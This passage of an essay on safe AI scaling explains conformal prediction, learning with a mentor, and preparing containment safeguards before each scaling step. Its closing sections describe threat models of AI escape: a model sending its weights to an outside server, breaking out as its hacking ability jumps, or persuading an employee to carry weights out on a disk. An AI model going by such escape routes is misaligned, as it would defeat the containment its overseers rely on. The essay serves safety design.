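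The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. The largest of fifty exchangeable gains is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first, so after 25 steps there is an even chance that one of the next 25 will set a new record. The 1 in 26 figure is an average over all the histories the developer could have had. If the developer's 25 gains were unusually small, the true chance is higher, and the developer can't tell this from the gains themselves.

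Acceleration breaks exchangeability because later gains tend to be larger than earlier ones. Suppose gains follow an exponential distribution and their average doubles just before the next step. The chance that the next gain exceeds all of the previous 25 then rises from 1 in 26 to about 1 in 6. This problem seems realistic, because METR estimates that growth at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

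Statisticians can sometimes repair the method by giving past observations different weights. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes researchers who have data from one hospital and want to run a trial at another with older patients. If the researchers know the patients' ages, they can give more weight to the first hospital's older patients. This works only if the first hospital had some. A developer about to train its largest model has no past steps at that scale to weight more heavily.

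### Limiting the rate of failure

The counting argument in the previous section is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set ranges with a chosen failure rate. Online conformal prediction doesn't need exchangeability. It widens the range after each mistake and narrows it after each success.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) combines this idea with SafeOpt. The user sets the number of trials, T, and the largest acceptable fraction of unsafe trials, α. SafeOpt tries only settings that are safe even at the pessimistic edge of its uncertainty band, and the new algorithm adjusts the width of that band after every trial.

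To do this, it keeps a running score s. After each trial,

new s = s + η(err − a).

Here err is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η controls how strongly the algorithm reacts, and a is a target rate the algorithm calculates from α, T, η and the starting score. An unsafe trial raises s and a safe one lowers it. When s is 0 or less, the band has no width and the algorithm uses only its best estimate. When s is 0.95, the band extends about two standard deviations to each side. When s reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, and the algorithm may try only the settings the user knew from the start were safe.

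Suppose the user allows 30 per cent of 50 trials to be unsafe, sets η to 2 and starts s at 0. The target rate a is then about 0.28. If the first trial is unsafe, s rises to 1.45, so the algorithm must return to a known safe setting for the next trial. That lowers s to 0.90, and the algorithm can explore again with a band of about 1.6 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the fraction of unsafe trials is at most α at the end of the run, whatever the unknown function looks like. The score s can rise only after an unsafe trial, and no trial can be unsafe while s is 1 or more, so s stays below 1 + η(1 − a). Every unsafe trial adds a fixed amount to the score and every safe one subtracts a fixed amount, so bounding the final score also bounds the number of unsafe trials. The algorithm sets a so that this second bound is exactly αT.

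This argument works only if a is positive, which requires more than 1/α steps. To guarantee a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would need more than 1,000 steps. With fewer steps, the permitted number of failures is less than one, so the algorithm would have to guarantee that no step fails. By the impossibility argument, it can do this only by staying with what is already known to be safe.

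In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave both algorithms a poor statistical model and ran them for 50 trials. The new algorithm kept the share of unsafe trials within its 30 per cent limit throughout. SafeOpt, which aims for no unsafe trials, exceeded 30 per cent for a substantial part of the run. The new algorithm also found better settings, reaching 97.5 per cent of the best possible value by the twentieth trial, compared with 94.5 per cent for SafeOpt by the twenty-fifth. SafeOpt made no unsafe trials when it had the right model and a large enough smoothness bound.

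They also tested film recommendations, counting a film as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. The new algorithm kept the share of unsafe films within the chosen limit across 100 recommendations to each of ten users, while SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films despite its target of zero.

When measurements are noisy, the algorithm may fail to detect some unsafe trials. A second version therefore treats near misses as failures, using a known limit on how often large measurement errors occur. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability instead of certainty. In a simulated chemical reactor, this version met its target at every noise level tested. SafeOpt met it only when the noise was high, which made it more cautious.

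### Why catastrophes are different

The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues describe as assumption-free makes no assumptions about the shape of the unknown function, but it does require that the algorithm can return to a safe setting after a failure and that the setting is still safe. Film recommendations easily meet this requirement, since a user who disliked one film can still enjoy the next. For AI scaling, assuming that a safe setting will remain available and safe after a jump may be no easier to defend than assuming a limit on the jump's size.

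Avery and colleagues give an example in which tolerating failures is reasonable. In a trial of a new blood-pressure drug, researchers might allow 1 per cent of treatments to work noticeably worse than the standard drug would have. If one does, the next patient can have the standard drug. A developer with the same 1 per cent limit could overshoot twice in 200 steps, including on the first step, and still be within the guarantee. The algorithm also counts each overshoot as one failure, whether it is by 1 point or 50.

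A developer can return to an earlier model only if the system that overshot stayed contained. Otherwise, greater caution on the next step doesn't undo the harm.

Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. The usual goal is for the average loss per round to approach zero, but for catastrophes the total chance of one ever happening has to stay small. The first can happen without the second. In the example that used the largest past gain as a limit, the chance of a new record was 1 in 26 on the next step, 1 in 27 on the one after, and so on. The average chance per step falls towards zero, yet the chance of at least one new record within 1,000 more steps is about 98 per cent.

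They therefore study an agent that can ask a mentor for help instead of trying every action itself. Their negative result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Their positive result requires that the mentor's behavior be simple enough to learn and that its advice for one situation work nearly as well in similar ones. The second condition is again a smoothness assumption, though the agent doesn't need to know the constant involved.

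*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and the share of situations where it needs help shrinks over time.

This design makes sense for a medical robot with an experienced doctor nearby. It is much less useful for deciding whether to scale up an AI system, because a mentor would have to know whether the next system will be dangerous, and nobody has experience with systems more capable than the current ones. The developer would also have to ask at every step, since every step is unfamiliar in the respect that matters.

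### Preparing safeguards before the step

A developer that can't rule out an overshoot can try to make it survivable. Before each step, it puts in place the security and other safeguards that a system beyond the threshold would need.

Suppose the system is at 80, the threshold with ordinary safeguards is 100, and the developer first builds safeguards that would hold up to 130. Ordinary growth of 4 points then leaves 46 points of room for a jump. The chance of a larger jump is about 1 in 2,000 under the exponential law and 1 in 1,000 under the Pareto law with α = 1.5. Without the extra safeguards, the chance of exceeding the available room was 1 in 99 under the exponential law. To get the same protection from a safety margin alone, the developer would have had to take its last step from 50 instead of 80.

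The developer can use these safeguards to survive a jump or to continue scaling, but not both. If it treats 130 as its new threshold and scales to 126, it has only 4 points of room and is as exposed to a jump as it was at 96. To stay protected against a jump, it has to keep halting below 100 until it has built safeguards for levels above 130.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the overshoot. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 on the step from 80, the 169 points calculated earlier under the exponential law become about 1,060 under the Pareto law. A developer who prepares ahead therefore still has to assume something about J.

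Until a more capable system exists, the developer can test the safeguards only against the current model. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a successful test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Security therefore has to exceed the abilities a model has demonstrated, but nobody knows by how much. A developer can make its tests harder by giving the current model extra help, such as the source code of the software that contains it. This may imitate a somewhat stronger attacker, but probably not one that thinks of methods the testers haven't.

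The safeguards have to be active before training begins. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could get around internal security and send its weights to an outside server, and safeguards that apply only at release would come too late to prevent this.

A jump may also weaken the safeguards that are supposed to contain it, because a system that suddenly becomes much better at hacking also becomes much better at breaking out. Suppose a step has a 1-in-100 chance of an overshoot, and the safeguards fail 1 per cent of the time in tests. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards instead fail in half of all overshoots, the chance of both is 1 in 200.

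The developer should therefore prefer safeguards whose strength doesn't depend on how capable the system is. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the hardware allows only one gigabyte a day to leave the data centre. Copying the weights over that connection would take nearly three years, however clever the model is. The limit protects only that route, and the model could still persuade an employee to carry a copy out on a disk.

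*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to limit how an improved but untested policy behaves in use, given an older policy known to be safe. The method caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old one did. It uses data from the old policy to find the loosest cap that still meets the user's risk tolerance. In experiments, it controlled risk in tasks such as designing biological molecules.

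For a language model, such a limit could require that no answer be more than ten times as likely from the new model as from the old one. If the old model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, the new model would give one at most once in 100,000, however large the jump in ability. But the limit also blocks useful answers that the old model almost never gave, and those may be the reason for training a new one.

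The guarantee holds only if the world the model acts in stays the same and the possible loss is bounded. The second condition excludes the infinite expected losses discussed in the section on heavy-tailed priors. The limit also doesn't protect against someone who steals the weights and runs the model without it.

If a developer meets the 1-in-1,000 rule by preparing safeguards ahead, the safeguards always have to hold for systems 43 points above the current one. The developer therefore has to build protection against systems it doesn't expect to have for more than two and a half years.
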